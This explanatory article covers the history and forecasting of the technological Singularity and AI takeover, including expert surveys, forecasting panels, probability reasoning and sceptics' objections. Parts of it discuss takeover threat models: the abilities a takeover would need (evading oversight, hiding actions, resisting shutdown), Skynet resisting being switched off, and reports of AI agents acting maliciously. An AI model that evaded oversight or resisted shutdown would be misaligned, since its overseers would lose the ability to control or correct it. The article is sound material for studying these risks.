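# How likely are the Singularity and an AI takeover, and why experts decline to rule them out

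## What the Singularity and machine takeover mean as forecasts

The technological Singularity is a hypothesised period in which machine-driven progress becomes so fast that people can no longer follow or predict it. An AI takeover is a hypothesised event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not anyone dies. News coverage often combines the two into one event that also includes human extinction. Most experts decline to say that either will happen or that it cannot, and probability estimates range from well under one percent to near certainty. The estimates vary partly because people disagree about machines and partly because they are estimating the probability of different events.

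### From Turing and Good to Kurzweil

In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing argued that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes this passage in a timeline of early arguments. Later writers rely on a mechanism from the British statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins, however, with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

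Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. Nobody did. That counts against his timing but not his argument, which doesn't depend on when the machine is built.

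The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its popular name at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored in 1993, though the word was already in use. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quotes a recollection of John von Neumann, the mathematician and computing pioneer, speaking in the 1950s of "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered greater-than-human intelligence the essence of the Singularity. He listed four routes to such intelligence, not all of which strictly needed AI: computers that "wake up", large networks together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain.

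Vinge expected a break by analogy with the gap between animals and humans. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such experiments faster still would open a comparable gap, and people would have to discard their models of the world. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He based these dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and allowed that the forecast might fail. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the computers of the day fell short of the brain by a factor of as much as ten billion, and hardware progress might level off before the break came.

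In *A singularity q + a*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) sets the Singularity at 2045 and describes it as the point where technical progress is too fast for "unenhanced human intelligence" to follow. He specifies "unenhanced" because he expects people to keep up by merging with their machines. He bases the date on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, under which the pace of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would hold some 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. In The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he compares this growth to lily pads that double every few days. They cover less than one percent of a lake when the owner leaves on holiday, and seven doublings later they cover all of it.

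Kurzweil concedes in the same chapter that growth would stay finite and would only look like a rupture. An exponential curve has no special point, and the "knee" where it seems to shoot upward moves when the graph's scale changes, so the year 2045 can't come from the shape of the curve. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, it comes largely from extrapolating hardware, combined with a guess about how much machine computation would greatly disrupt society.

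### Three claims under one word

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, complained in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supports his work, that people were treating three different claims as one. *Accelerating change*, which he associates with Kurzweil, is the claim that technological advances speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change next. The *intelligence explosion* is Good's loop, in which smarter minds make still smarter minds. The *event horizon*, which he credits to Vinge, is the claim that a future with smarter-than-human minds will differ in kind from anything people now picture.

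The three claims support one another in their mild forms but contradict one another in their strong forms. Strong accelerating change holds that progress follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely. In the strong version of the explosion, each improvement in intelligence triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, and progress outpaces the old curve. The strong horizon claim is that nobody can predict anything past the arrival of smarter minds. A forecast that extends today's chip trends to 2099 therefore relies on the first claim and contradicts the other two.

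The strong horizon claim, which would make every estimate of what follows a Singularity worthless, does not look true. Yudkowsky illustrates the claim with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. To know where Deep Blue would move, a person would have to play at its level. That is true, but a spectator who cannot predict a single move can still bet sensibly on who will win. Kurzweil similarly replies that physicists draw conclusions about black holes without having been inside one.

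The problem with the mild claims is that nobody has agreed on what would count as their coming true. In Popular Science's *What happens if AI grows smarter than humans?*, computer scientist Sameer Singh said that the lack of a consistent definition makes the Singularity hard to study empirically. In the same article, another computer scientist, Roman Yampolskiy, sees a small version of it in his own field, where new work appears too quickly for experts to know the state of the art. The Singularity has already started if the definition is loose enough, though it may never come under a strict one. It helps to use "Singularity" for the period of change that people cannot follow and "intelligence explosion" for the feedback loop that might cause it, since either could in principle occur without the other.

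### The Terminator picture

In James Cameron's 1984 film *The Terminator*, the American military hands its defences to a computer network called Skynet. Skynet "got smart", judged all humans to be a threat, started a nuclear war and hunted the survivors with robots. In the 1991 sequel, Skynet becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on August 29, 1997. Its operators panic and try to switch it off, and it fires on Russia, knowing that Russia will fire back.

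In the takeover scenario that researchers debate, an AI system would not need a body, hatred of people or consciousness. It could act through computer networks, money and the people it persuades or pays. In the usual version of the argument, a capable system pursues a goal that its makers did not intend and harms people as a by-product. In *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity* (Stone, 2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, says that whether a system is self-aware is a separate question from whether it is dangerous.

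Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists the abilities a takeover would require: much better long-term planning without supervision, hiding actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. An outsider can test for these without settling what, if anything, the machine feels. The film comes closest to the research on resisting shutdown. Skynet attacks because people try to turn it off, and those who worry about takeover expect a system with almost any goal to have a reason to prevent that, since it can't achieve anything while it is off.

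People can therefore object to the film without objecting to the claim. Emily Bender, a linguist and a prominent critic of the AI industry, told Stone that she does not worry about algorithms bursting into consciousness and deciding to kill everyone. Bengio could agree with her on that and keep his view. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang challenges the claim more directly. He thinks that people who expect machines to fight for their own goals are projecting the habits of start-up founders onto software. If he is right, the argument fails with or without robots. Melanie Mitchell, who studies intelligence in people and machines, points out that AI models learn from text that includes stories about rogue AI, and may imitate the AI in those stories. She doubts it would matter much to the people affected whether a model had a real motive or was playing a role.

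### Four outcomes that headlines run together

Kurzweil hopes for a Singularity without a takeover, in which humans merge with machines, change becomes too fast for anyone who hasn't merged to keep up, and no one loses control to an enemy. A takeover could also happen without a Singularity, if people handed control of their economies and armies to AI at an ordinary pace until they could no longer take it back.

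In a takeover without extinction, people would survive, but machines would set the terms on which they lived. Vinge had this outcome in mind when he wrote that physical extinction "may not be the scariest possibility", and he asked readers to think of the different ways humans treat animals.

Forecasters often set the threshold for a catastrophe at the death of 10% of people, which would be more than 800 million deaths. Such a catastrophe might not involve a machine with aims of its own. Bengio gives the example of a terrorist who uses virology information from an AI tool to start a pandemic. Governments would probably survive such an event, and humans would still be in charge afterwards.

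Extinction means that nobody is left.

Researchers use *existential catastrophe* to mean extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. A bloodless takeover would therefore count, but the deaths of 800 million people would not by themselves. *p(doom)* is popular shorthand for a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, but people use it loosely. Some who quote a figure mean literal extinction, as Axios notes, and others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society.

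A forecaster's probability depends on which event she is asked about, even if her beliefs stay the same. Suppose she considers 1,000 equally likely ways the century might go. In 120 of them, AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. In 30 of those 120, it kills everyone by 2100, and in 10 of those 30, it does so before 2050. Her probabilities for the three events are 12%, 3% and 1%. Each event includes the next, so the probabilities can stay equal or fall along the list, but they can't rise. A reader who saw the three figures quoted separately could mistake them for a disagreement among three experts.

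Takeover does not fit inside this sequence. On some of her cards machines rule and nobody dies, and on others a pandemic kills everyone while no machine rules anything, so logic alone does not determine whether takeover or extinction should have the higher probability. Adding a condition can also change a forecast. If superhuman AI arrives by 2100 on only 400 cards, and all 30 extinction cards are among them, her unconditional probability of extinction is still 3%, but her *conditional forecast*, the probability of extinction if such AI arrives, is 30 in 400, or 7.5%.

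### Possible, plausible, probable

An event is possible if nothing known forbids it. It is plausible if someone can describe a route to it whose steps all fit what people know about the world. It is probable if it is more likely to happen than not. Twenty heads in a row from a fair coin is possible, with a chance of about one in a million. A fire in a given house this year is improbable, but the owner buys insurance because it is plausible.

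Saying that an event "cannot be ruled out" means only that it is possible. The speaker may put its chance at one in a million or at 40%. A detailed story of how machines might take over can make a takeover plausible, but each uncertain step makes the story less likely. If a story needs five steps, and each has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has a chance of about 17%. That figure covers only one route to a takeover. The chance of a takeover by any route is at least as high as the chance of the most likely route, and nobody has a complete list of routes.

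### Credence, odds and evidence

A *credence* is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. A person whose credences are well matched to the world finds that about one in ten of the things to which she gives 0.1 come true. *Odds* express the same belief as a ratio of the chance for to the chance against, so that 20% is odds of 1 to 4 and 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Odds make it easy to see what evidence should do to a belief, by a form of Bayes' rule:

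posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a person gives a hypothesis before an observation, and the posterior odds are the odds she should give it afterward. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

A host expects a guest at seven, and her credence that he has forgotten is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. At half past seven he has not come. His absence is certain if he forgot, and she would expect him to be this late one time in ten if he remembered. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 divided by 0.1, or 10. Multiplying her odds by 10 gives 10 to 19, a credence of about 34%, so it is still more likely that he remembered.

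Her husband thinks less of the guest and started at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. After seeing the same empty chair, he moves to 10 to 1, about 91%. Neither has made a mistake. They agree on how strong the evidence is but remain far apart because they started with different estimates, and the same thing can happen to two people who read the same report about an AI system. If the host then calls the guest and gets no answer, but he never answers his phone, the likelihood ratio is 1 and neither of them should change their estimate. A second sign also counts for less when it shares a cause with the first, as when a guest is both late and silent because he is stuck on a train without a signal.

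Survey summaries can also mislead, because the *median* (the middle answer when the answers are ranked) and the *mean* (their total divided by their number) can differ widely. Suppose five people put the chance of some disaster at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 90%. The median is 2% and the mean is about 21%, but without the 90% answer the mean falls to about 3%. Letting a few high answers count in full is sensible if those respondents might know something, but it misleads readers who take the mean for the typical view. When the forecast is a date, the mean may not exist. A forecaster whose median year for some machine is 2050 sees an even chance of its arriving by then, but if she gives any probability to "never", she has no mean year.

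These distinctions began to matter to people other than specialists in September 2026, when AI researchers said publicly that there was a non-zero chance of AI killing off humanity within the next decade. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that "no other human activity poses this level of danger". By then, Axios reported, AI had become more powerful and more embedded in people's lives, and AI agents had recently acted maliciously on their own.

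## What expert surveys and forecasting panels report

A public warning like Coxon's shows that one specialist is worried, but not how many colleagues agree or what odds they would give. Since 2008, several organisations have tried to find out by convening panels, writing to thousands of researchers or recruiting people with good forecasting records. Typical answers range from below 1% to 10% or more, but the organisations asked different people different questions.

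### The sceptical panel of 2008–2009

In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) commissioned a panel to study the long-term effects of AI on society. Its 25 members included well-known researchers such as Barbara Grosz, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. The panel's brief mentioned Good's intelligence explosion, Vinge's Singularity and public anxiety about losing control of machines. After months of discussion by email and phone, many of the members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had debated the dangers of recombinant DNA in 1975.

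In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the panel's co-chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The subgroup on these topics wanted scientists to tell the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes". The co-chairs gave no probability or vote count, so readers can't tell whether "low" meant one in ten or one in a million, or how many members dissented.

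Some panelists also asked for research to define "intelligence explosion" better and to separate the different kinds of accelerating intelligence the term might cover. Horvitz and Selman wrote that this work would probably improve understanding of how likely each kind was. The request is in slight tension with the advice to reassure the public, since it is hard to call an event unlikely before defining it. The members could reply that they were judging the versions from novels and popular books, and that a better definition might produce a version worth taking more seriously.

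The panel met when, by the co-chairs' account, AI scientists openly called progress somewhat disappointing. Selman recalled in a later set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the panel had seen no great urgency and had felt that warnings from outside the field were too alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, "a good fraction" of AI researchers had changed their minds. His main explanation was that machine perception had begun to work, so older techniques for planning and reasoning could be applied to images and sound. Neural networks had needed far more data and computing power than was available in the 1980s. Researchers had not predicted their success, and many had abandoned them.

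No intelligence explosion followed, so nothing has refuted the panel's judgment that one was unlikely. But its members felt comfortable while holding a view of the field's pace that proved wrong within five years.

### The AI Impacts surveys

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported that their median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Respondents saw about a one-in-three chance that the development would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity, which covers much more than extinction.

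AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has since run a larger series of surveys, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. It published the fourth, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, although the answers date from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to researchers who had published in 2023 at six leading AI research venues. It received 2,052 responses, about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

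In the best-known survey question, respondents estimate the probability that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered this version in 2023, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. At the end of 2024, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%. AI Impacts pooled the answers of 1,489 people to three versions of the question and found a mean of 18.2%. About 51% of those people gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

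These estimates cover existential catastrophe from AI by any route. The chance of a takeover could be lower, or it could be higher for someone who expects machines to rule without causing such a catastrophe.

Opinion moved less between the two surveys than the doubling of the median suggests. People tend to estimate small probabilities in round numbers such as 1%, 5% and 10%, so the median stays on one of them until enough answers shift to the next. Roughly four in ten respondents gave 10% or more in 2023, and about half did at the end of 2024. The median jumped when that share passed half, while the mean rose by only two percentage points.

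Asked about scenarios for the next thirty years, 83% of respondents thought that AI making it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. On the speed of development, 34% would be most optimistic about the future if global progress were faster over the next five years, 34% if it were slower, and 29% if it stayed at its current speed. Most respondents (72%) wanted more or much more research on AI safety. A researcher can therefore give a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe and still want faster progress, perhaps because she expects large benefits or doubts that slowing down would help.

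### Questions about an intelligence explosion

The 2016 survey by AI Impacts and its collaborators asked researchers directly about Good's feedback loop, which estimates of catastrophe don't measure. Respondents judged how likely it was that a version of his argument was broadly correct. In this version, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and within five years this loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that their answers spread across the whole scale.

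| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% |

Half the respondents thus gave the argument at least a roughly even chance of being correct, seven years after the AAAI panel had expressed overall scepticism. The samples differ too much to show that opinion in the field had changed, and the argument assumes that machines already do most research. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) also includes a question closer to a forecast. The median respondent saw a 20% chance that global technological progress would increase dramatically within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and an 80% chance within thirty years.

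The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20%. *Superforecasters*, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts in scored tournaments, gave 8%. Tripling the pace would be dramatic for the industry, but it is well short of the tenfold speed-up in the 2016 argument.

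Researchers seem readier to discuss the idea than the AAAI panel was. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), all but two participants, who disliked the term, were comfortable discussing or at least speculating about an intelligence explosion as a natural consequence of automating AI research. The others differed widely on when it would happen and how fast, so their willingness to discuss it is weak evidence of how probable they found it.

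In early October 2026, the news outlet Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers about AI systems that help build better versions of themselves, which can then continue the process with little human help. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the results, 26.2% thought this ability already existed, 21.4% expected it within two years, and another 35% expected it to take between three and 25 years. Only three researchers (2.9%) said it would never happen. Those who think the ability already exists and those who expect it to take decades are probably picturing different amounts of human help.

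### The forecasting tournament of 2022

AI researchers know the technology, but few have training in forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, compared subject expertise with forecasting skill in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks. Participants first forecast alone and then argued in teams.

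The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The medians were about 2% for superforecasters and 12% for AI experts for a catastrophe by 2100 in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

The two groups barely moved closer together on these questions after exchanging evidence for months, though informed groups should be expected to. Either the arguments did little to persuade the other side, or the groups started so far apart that the same evidence still left a wide gap. A later accuracy check on the tournament's short-term questions did not settle which group deserved more trust.

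### Slow and rapid progress in the 2026 forecasts

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys in which AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public make forecasts. In the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute kept the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe, which is the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Panelists estimated the chance that AI would cause such a catastrophe, first assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and then assuming rapid progress. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

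Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these figures for the median expert:

| Progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The panel's risk estimates are five times higher under rapid AI progress than under slow progress for 2050 and 2100, and more than twelve times higher for 2030. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that this is partly because faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether the harm would reach a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to serve as warnings and prompt protective rules first.

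The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. Someone can therefore expect a serious AI accident and still give a low chance of catastrophe, and an accident they expected should barely raise their estimate of the larger risk.

All the figures in the table are conditional forecasts. To get from them to an overall probability, a forecaster has to weight each by the chance that its assumption holds:

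P(catastrophe) = P(slow) × P(catastrophe if slow) + P(rapid) × P(catastrophe if rapid)

A complete version would add a term for progress between slow and rapid. Suppose a forecaster accepts the medians for 2100 and thinks slow and rapid progress are equally likely, with nothing in between. Her overall estimate is half of 2% plus half of 10%, or 6%. If she gives rapid progress only a one in ten chance, her estimate falls to 2.8%. Two panelists who accept every number in the table can thus disagree by about a factor of two because they differ on how fast technology will progress in the next few years.

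The experts also estimated the risk of a catastrophe from any cause. With rapid AI progress, the median was 15% by 2100, against 10% for AI alone. The institute calculated AI's share of the total risk for each panelist, and the median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. Panelists who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming so involved in other dangers that a disaster without it was hard to imagine. If they are right, the 10% covers more than an AI takeover, because it includes the risk of wars and epidemics in which AI is one cause among several.

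The match between this 10% and the median in the AI Impacts survey is also a coincidence. The LEAP figure is conditional on rapid progress, covers only the period to 2100, and counts only outcomes with mass death. The AI Impacts question had no condition on the pace of progress and no time limit, and it included permanent disempowerment even if nobody died.

### How wording changes the answer

AI Impacts has unintentionally produced the clearest evidence that wording affects forecasts. It asks some respondents when there will be an even chance of *high-level machine intelligence*, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their date moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059, then 2047, then 2042 in the answers from the end of 2024. Other respondents, asked when machines will be able to take over every occupation completely, gave a date of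 2098.

An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply should also be able to do every job. Yet the forecast dates for tasks and occupations are 56 years apart. The authors said the reason was unclear, and that differences in the definitions and questions might explain part of the gap. Perhaps people who think of tasks picture a computer passing tests, while people who think of occupations picture priests, nurses and judges and doubt that anyone would accept a machine in the role, even though the question is about what machines will be able to do, whether or not anyone lets them. Both dates moved earlier between the last two surveys (the one for occupations had been 2116), so the trend is less sensitive to wording than either date.

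The dates also depend on how analysts combine the answers. Each respondent gives three points, each pairing a year with a probability. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the analyst has to fit a continuous curve to each person's points and then merge the curves, and that both steps require judgment. For example, if one researcher gives an 80% chance by 2042 and another gives 20%, averaging their probabilities produces a 50% chance, which matches neither researcher's view.

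Wording has a smaller effect on the estimates of catastrophe. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace defends the method and points out that four versions of the extinction question got similar answers. The 2023 results broadly support her. With a 100-year limit, the median was still 5% and the mean was 14.4% rather than 16.2%. A version about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control" advanced AI had a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%.

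Still, those last figures are inconsistent, because catastrophes caused by a loss of control are only some of the catastrophes that AI could cause and can't be more probable than the whole set. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual necessarily gave contradictory answers, but chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap when hundreds of people answered each. Psychologists have often found that people judge an event more probable when its description includes a cause. If a few added words can raise the median from 5% to 10%, the rise from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024 on the unchanged question is no larger than a known effect of phrasing. That rise may still be real, because the phrasing was the same in both years.

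Readers can also mistake a forecast of opinion for a forecast of events, as happened with LEAP. In one early question, panelists predicted what share of the panel would later choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of events. The Forecasting Research Institute at first presented their answers as probabilities of the three scenarios. But a panelist who is sure that progress will be moderate might still answer 20% for "rapid" because she expects a fifth of the panel to choose it. After readers pointed this out, the institute corrected both its report and *Introducing LEAP*.

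Critics also object to asking the question at all. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, they think that asking for the probability of extinction promotes the idea, and that speculation about the far future draws attention away from discrimination, loss of privacy and harm to workers. The first objection has some force, because a researcher who has never thought about extinction has to write down a number, and may choose 5% as a modest way of saying "probably not".

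In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also describes, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question. This is consistent with the AI Impacts medians, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about something else. But a headline such as "half of AI researchers fear extinction" would be false, even though half of those AI Impacts surveyed gave extinction a chance of at least one in ten.

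### Who replies

Nine out of ten researchers who received the AI Impacts survey invitation did not respond. If those who worry about AI were more likely to respond, the results overstate how worried researchers are. About 40% of respondents to the 2023 survey gave a probability of 10% or more. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a summary of the results, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calculated that if these people were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, they would make up only about 20% of researchers.

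His reasoning fits in one formula. Let *p* be the true share of worried researchers and *k* the number of times likelier they are to answer. Their share among the answers is then

*s* = *kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*)

With *s* at 40% and *k* at 3, *p* is 18%, which Christiano rounded. If the same bias affected the later survey, in which 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, about 26% of the field would still give that estimate.

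In the extreme case, everyone who ignored the invitation would have given less than 10%, and the roughly 760 people who gave at least that would account for about 4% of the addresses on the list. Nothing suggests that the bias is anywhere near that strong, and it could also run the other way if researchers who worry about AI avoid surveys or have left academic publishing. In 2023 AI Impacts compared response rates across groups of researchers and found most of them similar. Such comparisons can't show whether the people who did not reply held different opinions, because they use only facts that the organisers can look up.

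The invitation list probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. These researchers see the newest systems first, but they also have financial reasons to believe in the power of their products, so adding more of them would not clearly improve the estimate. The answers to the fourth survey were also more than 18 months old by the time it appeared.

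Samples of volunteers can be much further from the typical view. Before a public event at Harvard on the dangers of AI, audience members answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey, and their mean estimate was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap between this estimate and the survey's result partly to the audience's choice to attend, the passage of more than two years and the word "unimpeded" in the new question. Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and that, as Palisade acknowledges, safety teams are overrepresented. Such interviews can explain why somebody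 worries, but they are not a sound basis for estimating how many people do.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a survey that asked the AI Impacts question of 241 language models from 33 developers (language models are the kind of system behind chatbots). Their median answer was 10%, the same as that of the human researchers in the fourth survey. Letting the models reason for longer barely changed their estimates but widened their uncertainty, mostly towards higher risk. Language models learn from human writing, including the debate about AI risk and coverage of earlier surveys, so their agreement with people is weak evidence that people are right.

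### High answers and zeros

The mean in the fourth survey was 18%, nearly twice the median, mostly because of the high answers from a quarter of the respondents. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reads the quartiles from a chart of the results as 1%, 10% and 25%. On those figures, the lowest quarter of respondents adds at most 0.25 percentage points to the mean, the next quarter at most 2.5 points, and the third at most about six. The highest quarter must therefore add at least nine points, which means their answers average more than 35%.

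About three-quarters of the respondents put the chance at 1% or more, which is far more than most people would accept from a new aircraft or a new drug. They disagreed about how large the risk is, and the first and third quartiles differ by a factor of 25. Hanania is therefore right that an outsider has no consensus to trust on the size of the risk, but he overstates the disagreement when he concludes that the field "can't agree on anything".

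The quartiles also limit how many respondents can have ruled the outcome out. Answers to the 2023 question ranged from 0% to 100%, so at least one person answered 0%. In the fourth survey the first quartile was 1%, so at most about a quarter of respondents can have answered 0%. That quarter also includes everyone who answered a small fraction of a percent or exactly 1%, and anyone who answered 0% may have rounded down from a figure such as 0.1%.

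Cybernews asked 103 respondents how plausible it was that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Of these, 30.4% found it very plausible and 33.3% somewhat plausible, while 7.8%, or about eight people, chose "not at all".

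## The case for dismissing the scenarios

About eight researchers told Cybernews the scenarios were "not at all" plausible, but their survey answers didn't include reasons. People who dismiss the scenarios in public do explain why, though they disagree about how much their reasons prove. A few hold that machines can never take control. Others think a takeover is unlikely, or that worrying about it distracts from more pressing dangers.

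### Who says never

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, sounds more certain than almost anyone else in the industry. In an interview on 18 September 2026, he responded to Coxon's claim that AI developers believe the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "2030 is not going to be the end of the world," he said, and put the chance at 0%, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*. That figure applies only to 2030, but King (2026), in *There's '0% chance' that world will end in 2030*, omitted the date when paraphrasing Huang as saying that AI poses no extinction risk.

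On Joe Rogan's podcast, Huang came closer to ruling out a takeover. When Rogan described a fear that humans would lose control and stop being the "apex species", Huang answered that it was "not going to happen", but in his next sentence he made the weaker claim that it was "extremely unlikely". The headline of Zuhair's article, *“An AI Doomsday Is Never Going to Happen”, Says NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang*, uses the word "never", but Huang does not use it in the passage quoted there.

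The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel also put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 close to zero if progress is slow, but gave a figure 25 times as high for 2100. Someone can therefore agree with Huang that the chance is near zero for 2030 and still take the risk over the century seriously.

Huang's main complaint is that the estimates have no scientific basis. The podcast host Ezra Klein asked him about Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, who sees a 10–20% chance that AI causes societal collapse. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Huang replied that the 10% was "not grounded on science", and that Hinton himself had called such estimates a "wild guess" a month earlier. But evidence too thin to support an estimate of 10% would not support 0% either.

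He also called the doomsayers' track record "horrible". Correct predictions of human extinction can't improve that record, because nobody would survive to count them. Predictions of earlier steps can be checked, and many have been wrong. *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (2018) answers an older version of this complaint by arguing that many mistaken predictions don't justify dismissing every such worry.

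Finally, Huang questions the motives of AI leaders who issue warnings. "They must be doing it for ulterior reasons", he said, in a remark quoted in the title of Hong (2026). Huang has a financial interest too, since demand for AI chips has made Nvidia the world's most valuable company, worth $5.3 trillion. He told CBS News that Nvidia's success depends on the safe use of its products. Interests on both sides are a reason to check the arguments, but they don't show which side is right. Huang also accepts that concerns about AI safety are legitimate, and wants companies to assign engineers to address them.

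Other critics object mainly to the fear of AI. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker has argued about AI for years with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity between one in five and one in three. In September 2026 Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, on the grounds that such debates are a spectator sport, and called "most of the doomer scenarios" preposterous. However, the Chinese news site IT之家 reports that he takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, and favours careful safety engineering with independent oversight.

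Some critics think the whole discussion is badly framed. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* traces the alarm to an industry that profits from the belief that its products are beyond ordinary understanding. On this view, optimists and pessimists both advertise the technology's power, and journalists have been too quick to treat the people who build it as authorities on its future. That is a good reason to discount Coxon's word as evidence, but whether a takeover could happen depends on what the machines can do and would be inclined to do.

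### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. The goal itself, they argue, has to come from somewhere else. Animals got their goals from natural selection, which favoured creatures that survived and reproduced. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct and can serve whatever goals people set.

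Zador and LeCun think people miss this because humans are primates, and among primates intelligence helped individuals dominate others. Female Asian elephants, however, live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Both sexes are intelligent, so intelligence can't explain the difference. Zador and LeCun suggest that testosterone explains it better.

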